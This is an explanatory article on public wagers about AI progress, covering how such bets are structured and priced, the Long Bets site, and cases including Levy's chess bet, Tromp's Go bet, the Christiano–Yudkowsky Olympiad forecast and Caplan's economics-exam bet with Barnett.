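# Public bets on human-level AI and how they are judged

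## What a public bet on AI consists of

A public bet on artificial intelligence is a wager between named people, on published terms, about what machines will be able to do by a certain date, or what effect they will have. Such bets date back at least to 1968, when the chess player David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Since then, computer scientists, economists, bloggers and entrepreneurs have made bets about university exams, mathematics, economic growth and the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. The stakes range from about a hundred dollars to a few hundred thousand, and much of the money goes to charity whoever wins.

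Most people who bet publicly on AI want to make a forecast precise. Someone who writes that human-level AI is "close" can say ten years later that "close" meant something else, or that the systems of the day already qualify. A bet makes this much harder, because an opponent with money at risk has to agree to the wording beforehand and has good reason to hold the other side to it afterwards.

The best-known slogan for the idea is the title of a 2012 blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. He later argued in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that the prospect of losing makes people think harder and speak more exactly, so the tax reduces loose talk as well as punishing it. Bryan Caplan, an economist who is party to two of the bets in the table below, makes a similar case in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021). He grants that a single bet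 proves little, but he treats a long run of wins as a strong sign of good judgement. His colleague Tyler Cowen fears that an expectation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replies in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism.

For bets on AI, greater clarity is probably the more dependable of the benefits Caplan has in mind. The parties have to say what they mean when they agree the terms. Hardly anyone will build up a long record of bets on AI, because some take decades to finish.

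### The parts

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others used the social network X to work out a bet in about two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which summarizes the agreement, is a useful example because it spells out almost every part of a bet.

A bet needs a definite claim, because otherwise the parties differ only in general outlook. Here the claim is that real output per person in the United States will grow by at least 15% within a single year. AI appears in the title but not in the winning condition, so growth of that size from any other cause would also count. A bet also needs a deadline, because otherwise the believer can always answer "not yet" and the doubter can never win. The deadline here is the last quarter of 2033.

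The parties also write down resolution criteria, the conditions that decide who wins. In this bet, they chose a named series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and they compare each quarter with the highest figure recorded up to a year earlier. Using the earlier peak prevents a recovery from a recession from counting as growth. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 and then climbs back to 100, it has grown by almost 18% from its low but is no higher than its earlier peak. MacAskill also posted a clause under which only human beings count as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

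Without a test, two people can agree on a claim, watch the same events and each believe they have won. A test usually measures a stand-in for the thing in dispute. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus concede that a crash is hard to define. They set revenue thresholds for three companies and agree that meeting any two will count as a crash. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus, the AI critic discussed below.) Bettors can also write the test after making the bet. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules for a bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but leaves the detailed procedure to a future committee.

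An adjudicator is the person or panel with authority to declare the result. Without one, a loser who won't concede can keep the bet open indefinitely. The growth bettors agreed to choose an arbiter later, and only if the result was disputed or ambiguous. That is a small risk when the test is a published statistic, and they reduced it further by agreeing that if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the Bureau's third estimate for the quarter decides. Not having a named arbiter would be far more serious in a bet like the one Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage describe in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, where somebody has to decide whether a machine's book is of Pulitzer calibre.

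The odds are the ratio between what the two sides risk, in this case one dollar from the believers in fast growth for every four from the doubters. If the bettors don't state the odds, onlookers can't work out how confident each side had to be. The stakes are the amounts each side risks, here $60,000 against $240,000. Without stakes, the loser risks only embarrassment. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet a very large sum in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but an offer becomes a bet only when someone accepts it.

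The last part of a bet is the arrangement for payment. If the terms do not cover it, the loser may refuse to pay, or inflation may reduce the value of the winnings. The growth bettors index every amount to consumer prices but set no money aside, so the winners depend on the losers' honour and reputation, which is uncertain over long periods. A reader commenting on Econlib (2017) observed that Caplan's bet about the end of the world, to be settled in 2030, was also a bet that both parties, or their estates, would remember to settle it.

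### What the odds imply

Suppose that someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and that the chance of winning is *p*. On average the bet brings in *p* × *b* and costs (1 − *p*) × *a*, so the expected gain is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*a* + *b*) = *a*, and therefore

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A bet's break-even probability is the chance of winning at which it neither gains nor loses money on average. It equals the amount a side risks divided by the total of both stakes. At even odds, with $100 from each side, it is 100/200, or 50%. At 3 to 1, the person who risks $300 to win $100 needs a 75% chance of winning, while the opponent, who risks $100 to win $300, needs only 25%. The two figures always add up to 100%, since one side wins exactly when the other loses. In the growth bet, the believers risk $60,000 to win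 $240,000, so their break-even probability is 20%, the figure given in their summary. Remmelt and Marcus risk $5,000 to win $25,000 and state theirs as 16.67%.

When people care only about the average return, their acceptance of a bet gives a lower bound on one party's probability and an upper bound on the other's. In the growth bet, someone who thinks fast growth 21% likely should accept the believers' side, and so should someone who thinks it 95% likely. Someone who puts the chance at 19% would accept the opposing side, as would someone who puts it at one in a thousand. For this reason, Marcus and Brundage added a note to their terms warning readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacked confidence. He risked $2,000 against $20,000, so his break-even probability was about 9%, but he could have accepted those odds while being almost certain of winning.

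Sometimes a bet does not give even a bound on what the bettor believes. *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* reports a point made by the economics blogger Noah Smith, that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor holds. *Betting odds* (2015) gives the figures for Smith's own case. He took 50-to-1 odds from one acquaintance that inflation would go above 5%, and gave another 25-to-1 odds that it would stay below. Suppose the smaller stake was $1 in each bet. If inflation went above 5%, Smith would collect $50 and pay $25; if it stayed below, he would lose $1 and win $1. He could not lose money overall, whatever he thought about inflation. Tabarrok accepts the example but thinks it unusual, because most personal bets are too peculiar for anyone to find a matching bet on the other side. That seems right for most bets on AI, although somebody who expects to lose a job to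 AI might still bet on rapid progress as a kind of insurance.

Under a rule described on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, someone who is offered a bet should either accept it or change their beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable. The rule has exceptions, such as when the person doubts that the other side will pay.

### Long Bets

Two people can make a bet in an exchange of posts, as the growth bettors did, or they can use Long Bets, a website that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded in 2002 and that the non-profit Long Now Foundation runs. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly describes the site's purpose as encouraging responsibility in prediction and long-term thinking. Long Now Foundation's *Bet 1* (2002) is the wager between Kapor and Kurzweil.

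Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, anyone who registers under their real name can pay $50 to publish a prediction. The prediction must look at least two years ahead, concern a subject of social or scientific importance, and include an argument for it. Anyone may challenge it with a counter-argument. It becomes a bet once the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on stakes of at least $200 each, and the foundation approves.

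On Long Bets, both sides donate their stakes at the start to the Long Now Foundation, which invests the money. Half of the growth goes to the foundation for running the service, and the rest of the fund goes to a charity of the winner's choice, though the foundation cannot legally guarantee this. The odds are always even and there are no partial wins. According to the rules, a plain win or loss forces the bettors to be clear about their terms, but *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, partly attributes the site's low use to this restriction. If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their verdict stands; otherwise the foundation decides. By the time of its *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013), the foundation was announcing verdicts on subjects as different as the Russian software industry and the distance Americans drive.

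### Bets, markets and forecasting questions

People also put numbers on the future of AI in prediction markets and on forecasting sites, and these are easy to confuse with the odds of a bet. In a prediction market, anyone can buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain on average by buying at 60 cents or selling at 80 cents. Such trades move the price, which observers read as a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues for trusting this probability because, if another source were reliably more accurate than the market, a trader could get rich by following it. Traders can also sell before the deadline, whereas two people in a personal bet stay at the price they agreed on. Traders also don't have to find an opponent and argue over wording, which Branwen counts as a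 major drawback of personal bets.

A forecasting question involves no stakes. On Metaculus, the best-known site for such questions, participants enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. For example, a rule could impose a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not, where *q* is the stated probability. Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of that expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore have a reason to state their actual probability, whereas a bet reveals only a bound on the bettor's probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* cites critics who complained that on many Metaculus questions a forecaster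 could gain points even when as wrong as possible, which rewards answering every question but does little to reward thinking about the answers.

The same claim can be the subject of a personal bet, a forecasting question and a prediction market. Kapor and Kurzweil have a bet on whether an AI will pass the Turing Test by 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, turned the claim into a Metaculus question that has drawn more than 500 forecasters, and traders have a market called *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Metaculus users also forecast the Marcus–Brundage bet in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. A forecast of who will win a bet depends partly on how the forecaster expects the judges to read the terms, so it can differ from the forecaster's view of the technology.

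The table lists the main bets and open offers on AI by date. The people in the third column win if the claim comes true by the deadline. The offer *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* was open to anyone who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI means roughly human-level ability in all areas.

| Year | Claim | For | Against | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
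| 1968 | A computer will beat Levy in a chess match | John McCarthy, Donald Michie and, later, others | David Levy | 1978 |
| 1997 | A computer will beat Tromp, an amateur, in a match at Go | Darren Cook | John Tromp | End of 2010 |
| 2002 | A machine will pass the Turing test | Ray Kurzweil | Mitchell Kapor | 2029 |
| 2017 | The world will end | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Bryan Caplan | 2030 |
| 2021–22 | An AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | 2025 |
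| 2022 | An image generator will correctly draw at least three of five difficult prompts | Scott Alexander | Vitor, a reader of his blog | June 2025 |
| 2022 | AI will achieve a set number of tasks from a list (open offer) | Anyone who accepts | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | A fixed date, with renewable two-year contracts as an option |
| 2022 | AGI will exist (open offer) | Elon Musk, if he accepts | Gary Marcus and Vivek Wadhwa | 2029 |
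| 2023 | An AI will earn A grades on five of six of Caplan's economics exams | Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | 2029 |
| 2024 | AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks | Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | End of 2027 |
| 2025 | An AI will write mathematics papers on a level with the best of 2025 | Tamay Besiroglu | Daniel Litt | 2030 |
| 2026 | US real output per person will grow by 15% within a year | William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen | Benjamin Moll, Andrew Ho | End of 2033 |

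## Letting an outside contest decide: chess, Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

The easiest test for two bettors to agree on is a contest that other people already run. Chess, Go and the International Mathematical Olympiad had rules and officials long before anyone bet on how machines would do at them, and neither bettor can change those rules to suit themselves. The bettors still have to agree on which program takes part, on what computer, and by what date, and most of the haggling in the cases below was about these terms.

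### Levy's chess match

In August 1968, David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, went to a conference on artificial intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there, he won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the leading figures in the field. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982) report in *The Levy Bet* that Levy then offered to bet £500, worth $1,250 at the time, that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy took half of the bet, and their host, Donald Michie, took the other half.

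Levy was earning £895 a year, according to *The history of computer chess part 5 Levy's bet*, so he had risked more than half a year's pay. Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California later also bet on the machines. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the total then more than doubled, while Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* puts it at £1,000.

The bet was that no program would beat Levy in a match, so he would also win if nobody challenged him. For nine years he saw no point in a formal match, because no program was good enough. In a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he wrote that he changed his mind when a program called Chess 4.5 began to do well. In December 1977 he beat Kaissa, the strongest Soviet program. In August 1978, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, he beat Chess 4.7, which ran on a Cyber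 176 mainframe, by 3.5 points to 1.5.

Beating Levy at chess needed no definition, and nobody could dispute the score. The match ran into September, strictly more than ten years after the party, but those who had bet against him do not seem to have minded. Michie, McCarthy and Papert paid promptly, according to a February 1979 letter by Levy that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces.

Levy made a smaller bet in Moscow in December 1974 with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the people behind Kaissa. He wagered twelve bottles of Scotch against twelve of vodka that a program could not master one particular ending, king, rook and pawn against king and rook. No tournament tests one ending by itself, so the two men needed an adjudicator, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh, and Levy had to propose an examination for him to give. The program would try to win two or three theoretically won positions against Averbakh,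 and he would try to beat it from two or three drawn ones. Levy learned by telegram early in 1976 that the program had passed.

Levy did better with full games. In 1984 he won a second, five-year bet against the program Cray Blitz, and he did not lose a match to a machine until 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0. He had written in 1973 that he would still win if the original period were ten years longer, and he was right by about a year.

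### Tromp's Go match

In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan, the lowest of the expert amateur grades. John Tromp, a Dutch player one grade below that level, wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at risk. He offered to bet that no program would beat him over ten games by the end of 2010, and Cook accepted.

Cook and Tromp were still settling the terms in 2010, according to the match's website, computer-go.info. They cut the match from ten games to seven. The first plan gave each side 40 minutes plus 20 seconds a move, but the Go servers that would relay the games did not support that kind of clock. Forty minutes with no extra time was too fast, because an operator had to carry every move between a wooden board and the computer. At five seconds a move, this would use up 20 minutes of the program's time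 in a 240-move game. Cook and Tromp settled on 90 minutes each, with overtime of 20 moves in five minutes, the same limits as in the London Open tournament, held in the same building.

They also had to decide what counted as the computer. The 1997 terms allowed any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site, which ruled out a distant supercomputer. Cook thought a couple of networked machines would be reasonable but a cluster of twenty would be excessive. Tromp was happy with a cluster and agreed that a $5,000 limit made sense. They compromised by agreeing that Cook would use a computer in the room for the first two games and could connect to a remote one for the other five. Ten days before the first game, Cook had not yet chosen the hardware or the program.

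The choice of program probably mattered most. By 2009 Zen, one of the strongest programs, was rated 3-dan on a popular Go server, which suggested it should beat Tromp, by then a European 2-dan. Zen's author declined to take part, and Cook used Many Faces of Go, which was probably weaker. Tromp won the bet at the end of December 2010. In January 2012 he played Zen in a rematch, announced by the American Go E-Journal as a five-game series, and lost.

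Levy and Tromp both won their bets, but Cook's forecast was much closer than that of Levy's opponents. They had allowed ten years for something that took twenty-one, while Cook had allowed about thirteen for something that took about fourteen. Cook might have won on time with a different program, Zen, but that is far from certain. Zen had earned its rating against people who seldom played it more than twice, whereas an opponent in a match can study a program's weaknesses. Even so, the result alone makes Cook's judgement look worse than it was. If Cook and Tromp had also written down the year they each thought most likely, readers could compare their errors.

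The human side of the test had also changed. Tromp was two grades stronger in 2010 than in 1997, so a program that could have beaten him when he made the offer might still have lost the match. A win for Cook also would not have shown that machines were close to the level of the best players. In the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), one player who followed the match reminded the others how weak a 2-dan amateur is. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that the best programs remained at amateur level until 2015. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals.

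### A forecast about Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. A full solution to a problem earns seven points. About 8% of contestants receive gold medals.

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, were looking for a question on which their views gave different predictions, and they settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Neither man risked money, though people usually call the result a bet. They published probabilities, and whoever had given the higher probability to what happened would gain credibility.

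Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in February 2022. The bet was on whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing call to build a gold-medal system. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure and, after emailing him, treated his forecast as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to the harder feat of solving a contest's hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

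The Grand Challenge required the system to be open to the public before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle and said he was forecasting the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". This wording allowed for unreleased models. It also made the deadline less clear, because a system built in the autumn of 2025 would meet his description but not Christiano's.

The ambiguity mattered to traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, who argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now counted, and before it took place he explained at length how he would judge a claim of success. The market price was 45% after he posted these criteria and before the result was known.

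### The results of July 2025

OpenAI was the first to claim a gold-level score. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level score two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, so each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

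| Condition | Christiano's criteria | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Formal or in natural language | Natural language | Natural language |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Grading | The company's own, if defensible | Three former medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators, by the students' criteria |
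| Availability | A credible public announcement is enough | Unreleased experimental model | Unreleased; trusted testers to receive a version |
| Score | Enough fully correct answers for gold | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

Because of the time limit, Christiano would have rejected Google DeepMind's 2024 result even if the score had been perfect. Its systems reached silver level with 28 points, but they took two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

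The Olympiad refereed less than the chess and Go officials had. It had no part in marking OpenAI's answers, and for Google DeepMind its coordinators checked only the written solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the organization could not validate how much computing power the companies used, whether people helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

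The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, explained why such details matter (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions, lets all six work together and hands in only the best answer. Students who might miss bronze under the normal rules could then reach gold reliably. If they still fail, the leader can withdraw the team and never mention it. Levy and Tromp had an opponent who could object to such conditions, but the AI companies chose most of theirs alone.

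Christiano had dealt with some of these possibilities in advance. His conditions let a system write many candidate proofs if it picked one by itself, but a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Unreported failures did not matter to him, because the forecast was about whether any AI would succeed. Outsiders still had to trust that the companies had kept to his conditions, and Mowshowitz complained that outsiders knew almost nothing about how either system worked. He was more confident about the marks, because OpenAI had published its solutions and he thought someone would already have found any serious mistake.

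Christiano conceded. According to a comment under his original post, the Manifold market resolved to "yes" with his confirmation. Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that a machine would solve the hardest problem, and none did. That describes Christiano's view fairly, but he lost on gold, to which he had given a separate and higher probability.

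Other people attached different conditions to the same achievement. Barnett and Besiroglu included an Olympiad gold in the list of tasks they offered to bet on. azsantosk (2023), in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, made a cash bet that explicitly allowed closed-source systems and named an adjudicator for disputes. A market listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* relied instead on the Grand Challenge and a separate prize fund to declare a winner, so a trader could have predicted the July results correctly and still lost money. The market's last listed trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent.

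### How much the result should change anyone's mind

Suppose that a reader trusts the two forecasters equally beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

odds after gold = 1 × (0.16 / 0.08) = 2

The reader now trusts Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, or two-thirds to one-third. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is one doubling. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. The reader's trust would have moved from 50–50 to about 52–48.

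Forecasts of 67% and 33% would also have given a factor of two, because only the ratio matters. A reader who began by trusting both men equally would need to see four independent wins of this size to reach odds of more than 10 to 1, which is why Christiano wrote that he would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets. One commenter thought even a factor of two was far too much and suggested about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because each man had spent only a few hours on the question and neither had a carefully worked-out view.

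Yudkowsky won even though he also thought the event unlikely. A commenter who gave gold a 30% chance did almost twice as well by the same measure. A second commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given it more than 16%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet, since he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. If the second commenter was right, Yudkowsky's win is weak evidence for the distinctive parts of his view of AI.

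### Whether a contest is too narrow

A contest gives bettors a clear result, but it may measure a skill that matters little outside the contest. This limitation hardly affects the first two bets, which were about the games themselves. McCarthy claimed that a program would beat Levy at chess, and Cook's survey asked about playing strength at Go. Christiano and Yudkowsky, however, cared about how soon and how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and used the Olympiad only as a proxy.

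Christiano acknowledged in 2022 that his forecast mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on deeper questions about intelligence. Still, if an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

Christiano was cautious partly because four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and some types of problem are much easier for machines than for people. His main worry was that a traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit it. The 2025 problems did suit machines. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that a system had solved.

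But both systems that succeeded were language models that wrote ordinary prose proofs, not the kind of system he had worried about. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's model was not specific to the Olympiad and used general-purpose techniques. If so, the result is stronger evidence about AI in general than a win by a specialized prover would have been. But Gary Marcus objected that nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence that the model was general. Google DeepMind had trained its model further on theorem-proving and given it a collection of worked solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

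Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that skill at Olympiad problems would carry over to research. He recalled that he had arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and been no help to the research mathematicians there. Daniel Litt, who had already made a bet about research mathematics, pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years.

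Yudkowsky answered the charge of narrowness by saying that he had suggested broader questions before they reached the Olympiad. He had named several developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view of the future than on his own, including someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first until after the dangers of AI had reached a crisis. He was willing to bet on the second but could not find satisfactory terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

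## Using an existing human exam: Caplan against Barnett

Universities also have exams ready to use, and a professor can give one to a machine in an afternoon. Unlike the result of a chess match, though, the score on a written exam depends on a grader's judgment. In the best-known bet on a university exam, the grader is one of the two bettors.

Bryan Caplan teaches economics at George Mason University. In the winter of 2022–23 his colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that existing AI systems could do better than most of their students. Caplan tested ChatGPT on the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics course. He expected it to earn a C−, the grade he usually gives students who repeat a relevant slogan but show little understanding. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he gave it 31 points out of 100.

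Matthew Barnett, who was studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, thought a D was remarkable. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he recalled that ten years earlier a computer usually could not give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He offered Caplan a bet on how AI would do in the coming years. Caplan accepted because he thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what is promised, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception.

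### The terms

Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI and mark its answers as if it were one of his students. If it earns an A on at least five of the six, he owes Barnett $500; otherwise, Barnett owes him $500. The table lists the clauses and the problem each one prevents.

| Clause | What could happen without it |
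|---|---|
| The exams are Caplan's six most recent midterms | Either man could search through old exams for ones that suit him |
| Barnett selects the AI | Caplan could pick a weak or outdated model |
| The AI takes each exam only once | Barnett could run it many times and hand in the best answers |
| Five A grades out of six are enough | One strange exam could decide the bet |
| An A− counts as an A | The two men could argue over what "an A" means |
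| Caplan uses the same grading scale as for his students | Caplan could demand more from a machine than from a person |
| Barnett pays his $500 in January 2023 | Caplan might have to chase him for it six years later |
| Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or another economist both accept, who can replace an exam with the next older midterm | Caplan would have the last word on his own exams and marking |
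| After more than four exclusions the bet is off, and Barnett gets his $500 back | Appeals could drag on through ever older exams |
| If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 | Barnett and an estate could argue over an unfinished test |

Five out of six is a demanding standard. Suppose that an AI has the same chance *q* of an A on each exam, and that the results are independent. Its chance of at least five A grades is

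*q*⁶ + 6*q*⁵(1 − *q*)

An AI with a 50% chance of an A on each exam would win the bet for Barnett only 11% of the time. With an 80% chance the figure is 66%, and with a 90% chance it is 89%. These figures treat the results as independent, which they would not quite be, because a model whose answers miss what Caplan wants on one exam will probably do so on the next. Caplan later wrote that an even mix of A and B grades by 2029 would not have surprised him, so he could expect considerable progress and still expect to win.

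Tabarrok was a sensible choice to hear appeals because, although he is Caplan's colleague, he had taken the pro-AI side of the original question. He can only throw out an exam, not raise a mark. Each successful appeal brings in an older exam, whose answers are more likely to be online.

Caplan will also write many of the exams after making the bet, so he could fill them with questions that AI gets wrong. His students sit the same exams, which limits how far he could do this. He marks on a curve, so an exam that was harder for everyone would presumably lower the score needed for an A. The curve would not correct for a question that was hard only for machines, such as one about a remark he made in class, and Barnett would have to persuade Tabarrok that the exam was flawed.

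The terms do not specify whether the AI may search the web, whether Barnett may choose a model trained on Caplan's lectures, or whether he could try again with a better model if he lost an early test.

Barnett's early payment is an example of prepayment, in which one side hands over its stake at the start and gets it back, with a gain, only if it wins. It protects Caplan completely, but Barnett has to trust Caplan for six years. (In the end-of-the-world bets that Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes, Caplan is the one who pays first.)

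### GPT-4 gets two A grades

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about two months after the bet began. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, gave the model the labour economics midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

In January, Caplan had posted every exam question online with a suggested answer. A model trained on that post could repeat the answers without being able to solve the problems. This was the first explanation for GPT-4's result that occurred to Caplan, but several friends who knew the field told him that GPT-4 had no training data that recent.

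He tested the idea with a midterm that had never been online. He had just written it for a new course on economic problems and public policy, and he had no earlier exams for that course. Gray again ran GPT-4, and Caplan gave it 74 out of 90, the best score in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

| | Labour economics (out of 100) | Public policy (out of 90) |
|---|---|---|
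| A | 60 and above | 50 and above |
| B | 45–59 | 26–49 |
| C | 35–44 | 15–25 |
| D | 25–34 | 10–14 |
| F | 0–24 | 0–9 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – |
| GPT-4 | 73 | 74 |

The second result makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting Caplan's answers, but it does not rule out that his other writing helped. One question was about his essay on unpaid internships, which GPT-4 may well have seen in training. Students are supposed to read the essay too, so this is much less of a problem than a leaked answer key would be.

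### A bettor as examiner

Caplan acknowledged from the start that his marking was not blind, and that anyone who distrusted him could object that he was biased against the AI. The usual remedy, which the bet's terms do not require, is to mix the AI's answers in with the students' and remove the names.

Barnett's own test gives some idea of how much the grade depends on who marks the exam. He separately gave GPT-4 the labour economics midterm once, without hints, and marked it himself, trying to copy what he called Caplan's nitpicky style. He gave it 66, also an A. GPT-4 wrote different answers each time, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but some of the individual answers were similar enough to compare.

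The last two questions were worth 20 points each. One asked what happens when inflation erodes the minimum wage. In both tests GPT-4 wrote that employers' demand for low-skilled labour might rise, when it should have said that employers would hire more people at the lower real wage, with demand unchanged. Caplan took off three points for this mistake. Barnett took off twelve, partly for the same mistake and partly because GPT-4 was too pessimistic about the long run. The other question was about trade and immigration, and GPT-4 gave nearly the same numerical example in both tests. Caplan gave it 15 points and Barnett 9.

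On these questions, Caplan, who had bet against the AI, was a more generous marker than Barnett, who had bet on it. The sample is small, but it counts against the suspicion that Caplan would mark the AI down to save $500. It also suggests that two honest markers could easily disagree by a whole grade on a borderline paper.

Chance also affects the score. One true-or-false question asked whether a selfish student should care about failures in the credit market. GPT-4 answered "false" in Gray's test and earned 4 points out of 10, then answered "true" in Barnett's and earned 10. With one attempt per exam, Barnett must accept whichever answer the model gives.

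Some of Caplan's questions also reward agreement with him. One question on the public policy midterm was whether it would make sense for an effective altruist, someone who tries to do the most good per dollar, to fund an experiment on a universal basic income. GPT-4 said that an experiment could produce useful data. Caplan marked it down because, in his view, the real point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader complained under the post that Caplan was taking off points for disagreeing with his politics. The complaint seems fair, though a student in the class would face the same problem and would have had several weeks to learn Caplan's views.

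### The letter and the spirit

By April 2023, the literal terms of the bet no longer matched the disagreement that the parties meant to settle.

Under the bet's terms, Caplan had not lost. AI had earned two A grades, not the required five out of six, and nobody had run the full test. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) wrongly reported otherwise, with the interviewer telling Caplan that an AI had now got A grades on five of six exams. In the published conversation, Caplan did not correct this and said that he would probably lose. Barnett was more careful, writing that he was not yet sure current AI was good enough to win, since GPT-4 had not cleared the bar by much.

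Caplan gave way almost at once on the spirit of the bet. He and Barnett had disagreed about whether AI was one more overhyped technology, and Caplan now wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He still declined to declare that he had lost, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Under the simple formula above, that corresponds to an AI with roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. He also pointed out that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay, so waiting benefited him.

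Caplan has insisted on the exact terms of a bet before. He had a bet with the commentator Mark Steyn about withdrawals from the European Union, and he claimed victory on 1 January 2020 because the United Kingdom was still officially a member, although it was due to leave on 31 January. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan praises Steyn for accepting this without complaint. Holding Barnett to a complete set of six exams is consistent with how Caplan treated the earlier bet, and Barnett agreed to the wording.

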